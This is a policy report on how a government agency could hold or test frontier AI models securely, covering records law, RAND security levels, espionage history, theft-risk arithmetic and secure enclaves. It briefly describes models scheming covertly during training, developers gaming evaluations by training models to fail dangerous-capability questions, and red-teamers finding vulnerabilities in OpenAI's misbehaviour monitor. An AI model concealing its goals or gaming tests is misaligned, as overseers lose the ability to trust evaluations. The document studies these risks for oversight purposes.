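Congress is likely to request more information in 2027. Democrats take control in January and have criticised the administration for being slow to explain recent computer outages linked to AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. So far the requests have mostly concerned policy. A letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) asks how the administration decides to restrict access to a model, and requests an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary. A committee would rarely need the weights to investigate such questions. An agency could offer to show members sensitive documents in a secure room instead of sending copies.

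An agency's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct, can also see nearly all its records. So can the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Both have duties to protect confidential information, so the main danger is that they create additional copies on other systems. An agency can reduce this danger by inviting both to work where the material is already stored.

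A developer's opponents in a lawsuit, such as authors who claim it trained on their books, could subpoena the agency for the developer's documents. FOIA's exemptions do not apply to court-ordered evidence, but a judge can limit who sees a trade secret and keep it out of the public file. The agency can also argue that the authors should get the documents directly from the developer.

### State law and California's redactions

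FOIA covers only federal agencies. If CAISI shares a report with a state attorney general, that state's public-records law may apply to the copy, with different exemptions and deadlines. Before sending anything, CAISI should check the state's law and get a written agreement on how the state will respond to records requests.

California addresses some of these questions in SB 53, a frontier AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far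 as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Hattingh criticised this approach shortly before the bill became law, along with similar proposals in New York, Michigan and Illinois. He accepted that developers have valuable secrets but saw two ways the redactions could defeat the purpose of publication. First, a genuine trade secret might be essential to understanding a risk. For example, if a developer invented a new safety test that competitors could copy once they knew its basic premise, it could redact the entire procedure. Second, a developer could make a doubtful trade-secret claim for other reasons, knowing that nobody was likely to challenge it.

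Hattingh proposed barring developers from claiming trade secrecy over information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact that information for public safety or national security, and a law could explicitly exempt weights. He also proposed that developers submit their redactions, with reasons, to the state attorney general, who could contest a claim after giving the developer a hearing and a chance to suggest another way to disclose the information.

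He argued that states should do this early because the Constitution protects trade secrets. If a law lets developers keep every trade secret, they may claim compensation when a stricter law later removes that protection. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led to the publication of cigarette ingredients, even though the state had never explicitly promised the tobacco companies secrecy.

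Developers would probably object that they could not predict which secrets they would have to publish, because nobody can say in advance what the public needs to be "reasonably informed". An official who wrongly required publication could not take the information back from competitors. Developers might also write less in their frameworks. Hattingh's proposal partly meets these objections, because developers would make the first decision on each redaction and could choose how to describe their methods. It would be stronger if developers could also appeal to a court before publication.

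British law already includes a similar balancing test. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public body can withhold trade secrets and commercially sensitive information only if the public interest in doing so outweighs the interest in disclosure. The act covers UK AISI because it is part of a government department. A separate exemption, for information that someone else provided in confidence, does not require the same balancing. A developer that gave UK AISI its training details under a confidentiality agreement could rely on this exemption, although the courts recognise a public-interest defence to breach of confidence.

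A public-interest test would be much riskier for material a developer had shown only to government testers than for a safety framework written for publication. If a state official could later decide to publish training details from a confidential test, developers would have good reason to refuse voluntary access. States could avoid this by applying Hattingh's test only to documents that developers must publish.

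## Judging who would steal the material and whether an agency can stop them

Confidentiality agreements and exemptions from public-records laws won't stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model. Before an agency accepts a copy, it should work out who might try to steal it and whether they would find the agency an easier target than the developer. An agency that waited until it could keep out every attacker would never accept a model, and no developer can meet that standard either.

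### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including staff of frontier AI companies and government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each of the report's security levels is the protection a system needs against one of those classes.

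| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Rough resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate, opportunistic effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
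| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The same intelligence service could mount either an SL4 or an SL5 attack, depending on how badly it wants the model. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. An SL4 system might therefore keep out a foreign service for years, then fail once the service's government made the weights a national priority. A model that the NSA has designated a covered frontier model because of the model's cyber abilities would be an obvious candidate for that priority.

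RAND makes weaker claims for the highest security level. It says an SL4 system "can likely" stop the attacks listed for that level, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those listed for SL5. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

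RAND also suggests measures for each level, but describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An organisation that says it is "at SL3" could mean that it has adopted the SL3 measures or that it believes it would stop a criminal syndicate. An agency should ask which is meant, and be equally careful about its own claims. The SL4 list includes FedRAMP High, the strictest federal standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and the SL5 list includes protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence. A government body may already meet either requirement, but each is only one item on a long list.

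Additional, less secure copies of the weights are one of the 38 routes, and they matter especially to an overseer. RAND warns that thieves can steal the weights through such a copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive. An agency that accepts weights creates such a copy unless it protects them at least as well as the developer does.

### Work on a standard for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has since tried to turn SL5 into requirements engineers can build to. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding they need it.

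*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft, published in March. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. The draft protects more than RAND's report did. Besides weights, it protects research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, the data that goes into models, and outputs that a rival could use to copy them. It aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft.

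Federal agencies should find the draft fairly easy to read because it is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls they already use. Contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though the draft says they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against the best state attackers. They require outside data to be screened for hidden attacks, but concede that current methods fail against sophisticated adversaries.

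The answer to the first question favours government custody. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government has the powers SL5 requires, including counterintelligence support against foreign infiltration, and that companies have too little reason to pay for such security because much of the benefit goes to the public. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, proposes a national effort to reach that level. But these arguments apply to a government that has decided to use its powers, and they do not show that a small testing centre in the Commerce Department has an intelligence agency's protection today.

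NIST has begun writing its own guidance. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft that CAISI helped produce, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) list model theft, disloyal insiders and compromised suppliers among the main threats. They add that AI agents with access to a data centre can also act as insiders. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to other work. An agency can't yet certify a facility against it, because it is a threat analysis on which NIST plans to base guidelines later.

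Training details need a separate assessment. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the scale to the ideas behind a model, with 44 routes of attack and five matching levels. These ideas are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can give one away in a brief conversation. Limits on how fast data can leave a building help protect weights but would do little to stop this kind of leak.

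### Where developers stand

Outsiders mostly have to infer where developers sit on the scale. The SL5 Task Force speaker in *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, said that the companies do not state their positions publicly and that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 measures include storing weights only on servers.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind updated its safety framework, which now sets a standard called "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this standard is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. That sounds close to SL3, at least as an aim.

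According to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends SL4 to the industry and now requires its own security to cover insider threats. The recommendation does not mean Anthropic has reached SL4, because its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps recommendations for the industry separate from the roadmap for its own work. An unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company thinks the higher levels may be impossible to reach alone.

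The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. This is a commentator's estimate, but it fits the companies' own statements. An agency should therefore be compared with a developer that can probably stop criminals and many disloyal employees, but probably can't stop a determined, leading intelligence service. If the agency can show that it also meets SL3, a developer can't reasonably reject it for falling short of SL5, though the developer can still object to creating a second SL3 target.

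### Evidence of espionage

The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved know-how rather than weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with technology companies in China. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year from May 2022, and Google did not notice until late 2023.

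Ding already had permission to read much of what he took, so defences against outside hackers would not have stopped him. They also would not stop a government tester from taking training details the tester was allowed to see.

In early 2023, an outside hacker entered an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and took details of the company's technology, the New York Times reported in 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

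Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counts one leak of a leading model, arguably two, and both began with outsiders who had received the model legitimately. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, blamed the leak of one of its models on an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak involved a spy, and both companies had shared copies with far fewer precautions than a government tester would probably take. Still, the leaks support the developers' worry about giving copies to other organisations.

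The small number of known cases is weak evidence that theft is rare. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice, and a state that stole a model would want to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### What outputs give away

A rival can also get some of a model's value without stealing any files. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. The technique has many legitimate uses, but most American developers' terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

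In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' models. It alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, hid the origin of their requests by sending them through resellers, and used software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

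The advisory gives little of its evidence, and some of its dates don't match the models' release dates. It claims that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train two models, V3 and R1. DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, and the two American models came out in the second half of that year. The advisory may be referring to later updates of V3 and R1. Its list of Moonshot's sources also includes a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems are a reason to be careful with the details, but they don't refute the general accusation.

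If the agencies are broadly right, a tester's account is worth protecting even when the weights never leave the developer. The tactics they describe include extracting the chain of thought, which developers often hide or summarise for customers but may show to government testers. A tester may also have access to a helpful-only model and be exempt from automatic bans. A thief who took over such an account would get better material than a customer could, and the developer's usual defences would be less likely to stop them.

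An agency's test logs could also be valuable. The transcripts that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators probably ran to billions of tokens, similar in scale to some of the collections in the advisory. Much of that text would be repetitive and narrow, which makes it less useful for training, but an agency shouldn't treat logs as harmless just because they contain no weights.

### The government's record

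Foreign states and other intruders have repeatedly broken into unclassified federal systems. The dates below are the years in which the breaches became public.

| Date | System | What the intruders took or could reach | Suspected actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency | Background-check records on 21.5 million people, and personnel files | China, according to US officials |
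| 2020 | Networks of at least nine agencies, through software from SolarWinds | Emails and other internal files | Russia's foreign intelligence service |
| 2023 | State and Commerce Department email, hosted by Microsoft | Officials' emails, including the Commerce Secretary's | China |
| 2024 | Chemical-security tool of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Possibly chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments; CISA found no evidence of copying | Not publicly named |
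| 2024 | Treasury Department workstations | Unclassified documents | China |
| 2025 | Federal courts' electronic filing system | Sealed case files, according to press reports | Russia at least in part, according to press reports |

The CISA case most resembles what could happen to an AI overseer. Chemical plants had given the agency descriptions of their weaknesses and defences, as the law required. That law expired in July 2023, but the information was still on CISA's system when an intruder got in the following January. An AI overseer that kept developers' security plans after finishing its tests would run the same risk for no benefit.

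The breach of the personnel office could also help someone trying to steal a model. Background-check forms list debts, foreign contacts, and past drug use. An intelligence service could use these details to find people to recruit or blackmail. Some older employees of a testing agency may be in those files.

The emails stolen in 2023 belonged to CAISI's parent department, and CAISI itself did not yet exist. The theft is weak evidence of how well CAISI protects its own systems, but it shows that Chinese intelligence was already interested in the department. The British government attributed a long intrusion into the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections, to hackers linked to the Chinese state. The hackers could access the registration details of about 40 million voters.

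A regulator can also lose access to information after a breach. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, disclosed that intruders had read officials' emails about the banks' financial condition. JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by sending the regulator less information electronically, according to press reports. The law requires banks to cooperate with their supervisor, but AI developers that take part in testing by agreement could withdraw.

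This list is not fair evidence that the government is worse at security than the developers. Agencies usually have to report serious breaches to Congress, while a company that lost an unreleased model might tell nobody. The federal government also has far more systems to defend than a single company does. In at least four of the six cases in the table, the attackers got in through a supplier's product, and many companies use the same suppliers. The record does show that an agency shouldn't put a frontier model on its ordinary office network.

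### Classified systems and their insiders

The government keeps weapons designs and intelligence secrets on classified networks. As far as the public knows, none of the breaches in the table reached one. Because these networks are separated from the internet, they would have blocked the remote routes used in most of the breaches, and few companies have comparable networks.

Disconnecting a network from the internet doesn't keep out every remote attacker. In 2008 malware from a foreign intelligence agency spread through classified US military networks after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop. RAND lists digital access to disconnected networks as one route of attack, and counts the Iranian nuclear programme among the heavily protected targets that attackers have breached.

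The most damaging known losses have come through trusted people. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer, copied many of the agency's hacking tools and gave them to WikiLeaks. The CIA's review estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, and the upper figure equals about 16 copies of a 2.1-terabyte model. It also concluded that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the agency might never have discovered the theft.

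The NSA also lost hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. How the group got them is still not publicly known. Criminals and states soon used the tools, one of which helped spread WannaCry, a ransomware attack that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. This may be the best precedent for the theft of a model with strong cyber abilities, since the tools let much less skilled attackers do what had previously required the NSA.

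These cases weaken the argument for moving every test to an intelligence agency, but they don't show that a developer would do better. Ding copied Google's files for about a year. A government testing team could also be much smaller than a developer's workforce, leaving fewer people to vet and watch. On the public evidence, a classified system is probably safer than a developer's against remote attack, and its advantage against insiders depends on how few people have access and how closely the agency monitors them.

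### The risk of a second copy

As a hypothetical example of the risk an agency's copy might add, suppose thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year, and a 3% chance of stealing them from an agency that holds a copy all year. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither copy is stolen is 0.95 × 0.97, or about 92.1%. The chance of at least one theft is about 7.9%, compared with 5% if the agency had no copy.

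If the agency deletes its copy after 30 days, and its risk is constant through the year, the chance that its copy stays safe is 0.97^(30/365), or about 99.75%. The total chance of a theft is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.9975), or about 5.2%. The agency's copy adds about a quarter of a percentage point to that total, compared with almost three points if the agency kept it all year.

Short retention could outweigh worse security. An agency with a 10% yearly risk of theft would raise the total risk to only about 5.8% if it held the model for 30 days, compared with 7.9% for a safer agency that kept its copy all year.

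This benefits each developer more than it benefits the public. An agency that tests one model after another for 30 days each will always hold a model that someone could steal, so its yearly chance of losing some developer's model is still 3%, however quickly it deletes each one.

The two risks are unlikely to be independent, because the agency and the developer may rely on the same supplier, and a state that wants the model may attack both. By itself, this overlap would make the total risk lower than if the two were independent. If the individual risks stay at 5% and 3%, the total must lie between 5% and 8%. It would be 5% if every theft from the agency happened in a year when thieves also stole from the developer, and 8% if the two thefts never happened in the same year.

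A bigger problem is that the second copy may raise the individual risks. To transfer the model, the developer has to open a new route out of its systems. A thief could also use the agency's notes on the developer's defences to attack the original. If these raised the developer's risk from 5% to 6%, the total risk with a copy held for a year would be about 8.8%. The agency's risk could also rise, since a state would have more reason to attack the agency if it learned that the agency held models from several developers.

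A constant rate is also doubtful. The SolarWinds attackers were inside some agencies for months before anyone noticed. Intruders already in an agency's network could copy a model within hours of its arrival, and deleting it 30 days later would make no difference. Suppose half of the agency's 3% risk comes with the transfer and the rest is spread evenly over the year. A copy kept for 30 days would then carry a risk of about 1.6%, and the total risk would be about 6.5% instead of 5.2%.

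The timing of government tests could make this worse, because a model is probably most attractive to a thief shortly before its release, when nobody outside the company can use it. But an outsider starting from scratch might need more than 30 days to find the copy and plan a theft. The calculation also assumes the agency deletes everything on time. If a backup survives, the risk lasts as long as the backup does, and the agency may not know it still has anything to protect.

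## Choosing where the model sits during an evaluation

An agency can avoid creating a second copy of a model by testing it on machines the developer controls, but it then depends on the developer for honest answers and may have to show the developer its tests. Options include logging in remotely, working in the developer's building, and holding a copy in a government facility. A newer option is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment that runs agreed code on data neither side can read freely.

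### Hiding the tests from the developer

Most of the debate about access concerns the developer's secrets, but evaluators have secrets too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the conflict with sets. P_M is everything the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is everything the evaluator needs from the owner. A privacy problem exists if the sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), for example because the evaluator needs activations that the owner wants to hide. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs something the evaluator wants to hide (P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅). Test questions are the obvious example, since the owner's servers have to receive them to answer them.

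An evaluator hides its questions mainly because a model that has trained on them can score well without having the ability they measure. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong signs of leaked test data in the training of about half of 31 models. A developer may cause a leak without bad faith, by logging the questions and later training on its logs. Developers can promise not to keep logs, but an evaluator usually can't check. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, and not the fully private one. In a test for dangerous abilities, a leak could make the model look safer than it is, since a developer could train it to refuse or fail those questions.

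Government test questions can themselves also be dangerous. A question about making a nerve agent may contain part of the answer, and a reader would learn from a full set of questions what officials fear and how much they know. If the questions are classified, ordinary remote testing is impossible, because the agency can show them only to people with clearances and a need to know, and the model's answers may be classified too.

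### Remote access

With remote access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the evaluators log in from their own offices. They can run any black-box test and any deeper tests the developer's interface allows. A thief who broke into the agency could take its test questions, results and perhaps a working login to a helpful-only model, but not the weights.

When an agency tests a model by remote access, the developer can read everything the agency sends. The developer could also distort the result by answering from a different model, or by turning safeguards on when it recognised a test. Goyal and colleagues found, using small classifiers, that an auditor who sees only a model's predictions has almost no chance of noticing a carefully chosen substitute. No developer is publicly known to have cheated a government tester in this way, and one that was caught would lose a great deal of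 trust. Remote access is usually good enough for unclassified questions about a cooperative developer's model.

### Evaluators on the developer's premises

Evaluators who work in the developer's building can see far more without removing any material. They can read raw logs, watch staff run the tests and ask why a result looks odd. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries that would suit such visits, including escorts, staff vetting and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. The main remaining risk to the developer is that visitors could later disclose what they remember.

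Some tests would be very hard to do on machines the developer doesn't control. Apollo, the private evaluator, wants outsiders to examine training runs as well as finished models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Apollo expects signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, to peak partway through training and disappear before the final version, which is the one everybody tests. To find those signs, an evaluator would need intermediate versions of the model and large amounts of its raw reasoning text, and ideally the training data and a record of how the developer responded to each warning. Apollo suggests doing this work on machines the developer controls, with a limit on how fast data can leave them.

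The developer could still show visitors the wrong model or incomplete records, but it would have to involve more of its staff in the deception and keep their stories consistent. The tests are harder to protect, because the evaluators run them on the developer's machines. The agency could keep the questions on its own laptop, but it would still have to send them to the model on those machines. Classified tests would also need a room and a computer system the government had approved for classified work.

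In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. The pledges concern third parties, so they do not by themselves entitle a government agency to place its own staff in either company. An agency that wanted to rely on embedded evaluators would need to know whether they can choose their own questions, query unreleased models, read raw logs, and report to the government without the company's consent.

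The work that outsiders are known to have done is narrower than a standing presence. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models for misbehaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also examined Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a report from February 2026, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can do that kind of work from anywhere, but has to rely on the company to know which documents matter. Someone who worked in the building for months would have a better chance of learning what to ask for, but also more opportunity to become friendly with the people under review.

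### How a secure enclave works

Enclaves began as a way to use a cloud company's computers without trusting the company. In an ordinary cloud service, the host could read a customer's data or run a different program from the one the customer requested. An enclave is meant to prevent both. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the operating system's core cannot read the enclave's memory, the usual debugging tools do not work inside it, and the enclave can produce a signed proof of the code it is running.

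That proof, called an attestation, depends on a secret the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses it to sign a list of hashes, short strings computed from each piece of software as it loads. Changing even one character of the software changes its hash. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its genuine chips, so anyone can check the signature.

Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can use this to test a model without showing each other their secrets. In outline:

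1. The two sides agree on the test, on the software and on who will receive the results. If they need to, they exchange a mock model and mock questions so that each can write code that fits the other's.
2. One side rents and starts the machine. It gains the power to switch the machine off, but no other privilege.
3. The chip signs the hashes of the software. Each side checks the signature, compares the hashes with the ones it expected, and confirms that the report is new and not a recording of an old one.
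4. The developer sends in the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in the questions and the code for the test. Everything travels over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have agreed.
6. The enclave releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

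The fifth step is the hardest, because the developer's code may be a trade secret. Before approving the code, the evaluator needs to know that it won't copy the questions and send them out. The proposed solution lets the developer hide the secret parts, provided those parts call only functions from an agreed list. These functions do basic mathematics and can't send data anywhere. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list, so the evaluator can know that the hidden code won't send out the questions without having to read it. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

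### The OpenMined pilots

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for this kind of shared computing, ran its first trial with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used stand-ins for anything sensitive. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test was five rows from a public biology dataset. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The trial showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but neither had put a real secret at risk.

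In March 2026 CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study ways to run evaluations when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards. But the agreement covers only research, and the announcement does not commit any developer to putting a frontier model in an enclave for CAISI.

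The first test with real secrets on both sides came in the summer of 2026. AVERI, the non-profit auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that no model had seen before. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

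Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research. The public therefore learned that the method works, but not whether the model is safe.

Trask and colleagues do not give the size of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which ran on a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. If all the weights were in that memory, the model had fewer than 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 80 billion at one byte. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters would need at least 27 such chips at two bytes per parameter, or 14 at one byte. Flash-Lite was also the cheapest model in its family and had been on general release since July 2025, so Google's description of it as "frontier-class" is generous.

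The pilot also fell short of its design in three ways. First, Google's code relied on proprietary functions that would have been too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check it against the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Second, outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its published source and get the same hash, because the build process uses Google's private signing keys. Third, Google's services signed and verified the attestation.

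Google owned the model, hosted it in its cloud and took part in the checking process. The weights never had to leave its infrastructure, which made the test easy for Google to accept. AVERI had strong protection against its questions accidentally leaking into training data, which was the main purpose, but much weaker protection against a determined attempt by Google to read them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, suggest the method will matter most for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies. A government with classified questions would want someone other than the developer to run the machine and verify the proof.

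### Larger models and deeper tests

A test on a much larger model gives a better idea of the slowdown. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 chips. One of the researchers had already argued for this kind of protected access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025). The company that supplied the enclave, which has an interest in selling more, published the results in a post, *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026).

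The enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use, roughly in line with the under-5% figure that Trask and colleagues cite from Nvidia for their own set-up. With a UK AISI tool attached that copies out the model's activations, the slowdown was 33.4%.

The difference comes from traffic between the main processor (CPU) and the AI chip (GPU). The CPU sends the GPU hundreds of instructions for each token. Normally the software records the sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The tool has to interrupt the model at each layer, so the CPU sends every instruction separately, and in an enclave each one crosses an encrypted link. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also found that the transfers are the bottleneck and that the GPU itself hardly slows down. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid much of the slowdown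 by interrupting the model only at the layers under study.

In a set of comparison runs, the tool alone raised the time for the same task from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds, and adding the enclave raised it to 2.168 seconds. For an agency that wanted activations, most of the slowdown would therefore come from the tool. Neither slowdown seems large enough to rule out enclaves for a government test. Because GLM-5.1 is public, the experiment could not show whether a developer would trust an enclave with a secret model of that size.

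People's time is a bigger obstacle. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and Charnock and colleagues add that all parties have to be online at the same time. An enclave works best for a fixed list of questions, which the two sides can approve once. It works less well for an expert who tries to break a model's safeguards and changes approach after every answer, unless the developer approves an open-ended chat in advance. Tests that give the model tools and a network to attack would require reviewing far more code.

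### Where enclaves can fail

An attestation proves which software is running, but that software may still have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages in enclaves. The firm found 28 problems, including eight serious enough that attackers could have used them to bypass the privacy guarantees. One general lesson was that software in an enclave should never trust data that the hashes don't cover. Meta has a large security staff and still had these problems in a major product, so an agency should expect problems in its own system and pay for an independent review.

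The hardware can fail too. In 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract protected data with inexpensive equipment attached to its memory, and in some cases could forge the attestation. These attacks don't require the cloud host and the chip's manufacturer to conspire, as breaking an enclave in theory would. Manufacturers generally do not claim to protect against them. The host always has physical access, so the choice of host still matters. A failure exposes the agency's tests if the developer runs the machine, the weights if the agency runs it, and potentially both if a neutral host does.

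Large models add a difficulty because they need many chips working together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between the chips could reveal details of a model even if the messages were encrypted. The 2026 pilot avoided the issue by using one chip.

Government rules require classified information to stay on approved systems, and an enclave's encrypted memory does not by itself make a commercial cloud machine qualify. For classified tests, an agency could put enclave hardware in its own approved facility. The weights would then sit in a government building, but agency staff could not read them without attacking the hardware.

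### A copy in a government facility

An ordinary government copy of the model gives the agency the most freedom. The agency can hide its tests completely, use classified questions, train the model further, examine any part of it and repeat a test without asking. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that evaluators from other agencies join CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security. Those evaluators might also be able to access the weights, unless the agreement says otherwise.

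In exchange, the developer can no longer see what happens to its model. It cannot tell whether the agency ran the tests properly, and if the questions are classified, it may not be able to challenge a damaging result. It might also have to hand over the software that runs the model, which can reveal as much about the developer's methods as the weights do. A breach could expose the model, the tests and the results together.

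There is little precedent for such a copy. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of frontier weights so that it could keep a benchmark secret. They say that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees.

NIST plans to test AI on questions that developers cannot see. It has announced a "sequestered testbed environment" for researchers, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes an initiative for independent evaluations with blind datasets. This would suit owners who don't mind submitting their models, but a frontier developer would want much stronger security than a blind test requires.

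| | Remote access | Developer's premises | Joint enclave | Government facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the weights | Developer | Developer, and evaluators if it allows them | Developer, if the enclave holds | Developer and authorised government staff |
| Who can see the tests | Agency and developer | Agency and usually developer | Agency, if the enclave holds | Agency |
| Which tests are possible | Black-box tests, and deeper ones the interface allows | Nearly any, plus records and interviews; classified tests only on an approved system | Tests whose code both sides approve, best with fixed questions | Nearly any, including classified tests and further training |
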